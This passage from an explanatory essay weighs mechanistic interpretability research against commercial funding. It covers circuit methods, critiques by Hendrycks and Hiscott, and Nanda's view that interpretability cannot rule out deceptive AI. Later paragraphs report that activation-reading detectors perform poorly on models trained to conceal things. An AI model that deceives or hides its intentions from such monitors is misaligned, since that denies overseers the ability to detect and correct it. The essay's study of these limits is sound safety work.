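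Gao thinks the field can measure its progress. Researchers look for a circuit, the set of components that produces a particular behaviour, and test it by replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations. If the model still does the task, the circuit is enough to explain the behaviour. A well-known 2022 study examined how a model decides which of two people a sentence refers to. It found a circuit of over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team at OpenAI can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

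The comparison gives the newer method an advantage, because Gao's team trained new, small models to have simple circuits, while the earlier researchers studied an existing model as it was. Gao acknowledges the difference and guesses that researchers can extend the method to existing models. He also reports that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise.

Academic prestige can apparently also steer researchers away from difficult problems, even with no customer involved. A researcher who applies a stricter test may work harder and still get a result that looks no more impressive than older ones, so few want to write the paper. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more.

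A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubts that the goal is achievable. To answer one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer, which requires understanding the rest of the network. Later components can also compensate when a researcher switches one off, which makes experiments misleading.

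Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, had gone further in May 2025. He and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which nobody predicts by following individual molecules. A large model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up about a kilobyte, so the explanation must be about a billion times smaller. It mostly leaves out unusual cases, where the dangers often are. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a Google DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months finding components involved in one task. Those components explained the task less well when its format changed slightly.

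Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from a decade of interpretability "roughly nonexistent". That was too harsh even then, and the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year is a clear counterexample. But the audit used a steering vector, which fits the alternative they recommend, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons without tracing each mechanism. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he has a stake in the argument.

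They think mechanistic interpretability gets attention because Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers favour it, despite its poor results. If they are right, developers and donors have pushed the field towards full understanding, and customers who ask for working tools may be offsetting that push.

Nanda's position is between Gao's and Hendrycks's. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), also a personal view, he argues that interpretability can't show that a model is not deceptive, because researchers would have to know that they had missed nothing. He used to agree with the common argument that a deceptive model can fake its answers much more easily than its internal processing. He now thinks that people who make this argument hold tests of behaviour to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. One person replied to his post that the best explanations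 so far account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they cover.

Nanda still wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect safeguards because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. If two detectors each miss 20% of deceptive acts and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 4%, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same acts. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective.

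Commercial money distorts the field less if Nanda is right than if Gao is, because developers need many of the same cheap detectors for safety that customers want for everyday faults. Someone would still have to test those detectors on models that conceal things. Gao's programme overlaps much less with what customers buy, because a perfect account of a very small model solves no one's current problem. Even so, OpenAI, which has enormous product revenue, employs him to work on it.

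### What money explains, and what results explain

The order of events makes commercial money an unlikely cause of the field's retreat from the goal of full understanding. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued in 2023 that most mechanistic research wasn't aimed at being useful, a year before Ho and his co-founders started Goodfire. Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research in March 2025, a month before Goodfire announced its $50 million round. The DeepMind team's wider change of direction came two months before Goodfire's $150 million round. Disappointing results and the more urgent need to study misbehaviour in new models explain these decisions better.

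The influence of commercial money is harder to judge at Anthropic. In 2023, Chris Olah wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that its researchers were trying to lay a foundation for the field, above all by solving superposition. By the end of 2026, after the company's revenue had grown very quickly, the team had turned to work that would be useful sooner. A commercial motive is possible, but the team's new priorities are safety problems in Anthropic's own models rather than features customers have asked for.

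Commercial money explains where some researchers now work and why Goodfire keeps some methods private. It has also paid for platforms that can run experiments on very large models. It may have affected which faults Goodfire works on, but the motives are hard to separate, because caution about safety and commercial interest would both favor problems such as hallucination. Balsam says the company uses its training methods on such problems, where the stakes are low and the results measurable. He would not currently recommend using them to make a model less deceptive, because nobody understands them well enough.

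Deception is difficult to study with any kind of funding. Google DeepMind's team, which has no customers to please, thinks researchers could reasonably leave lie detection alone until they find better natural examples. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, studied it anyway and showed that detectors that read activations do badly on models trained to conceal something. A company selling such detectors would have had little reason to fund that experiment and even less reason to publish the results.
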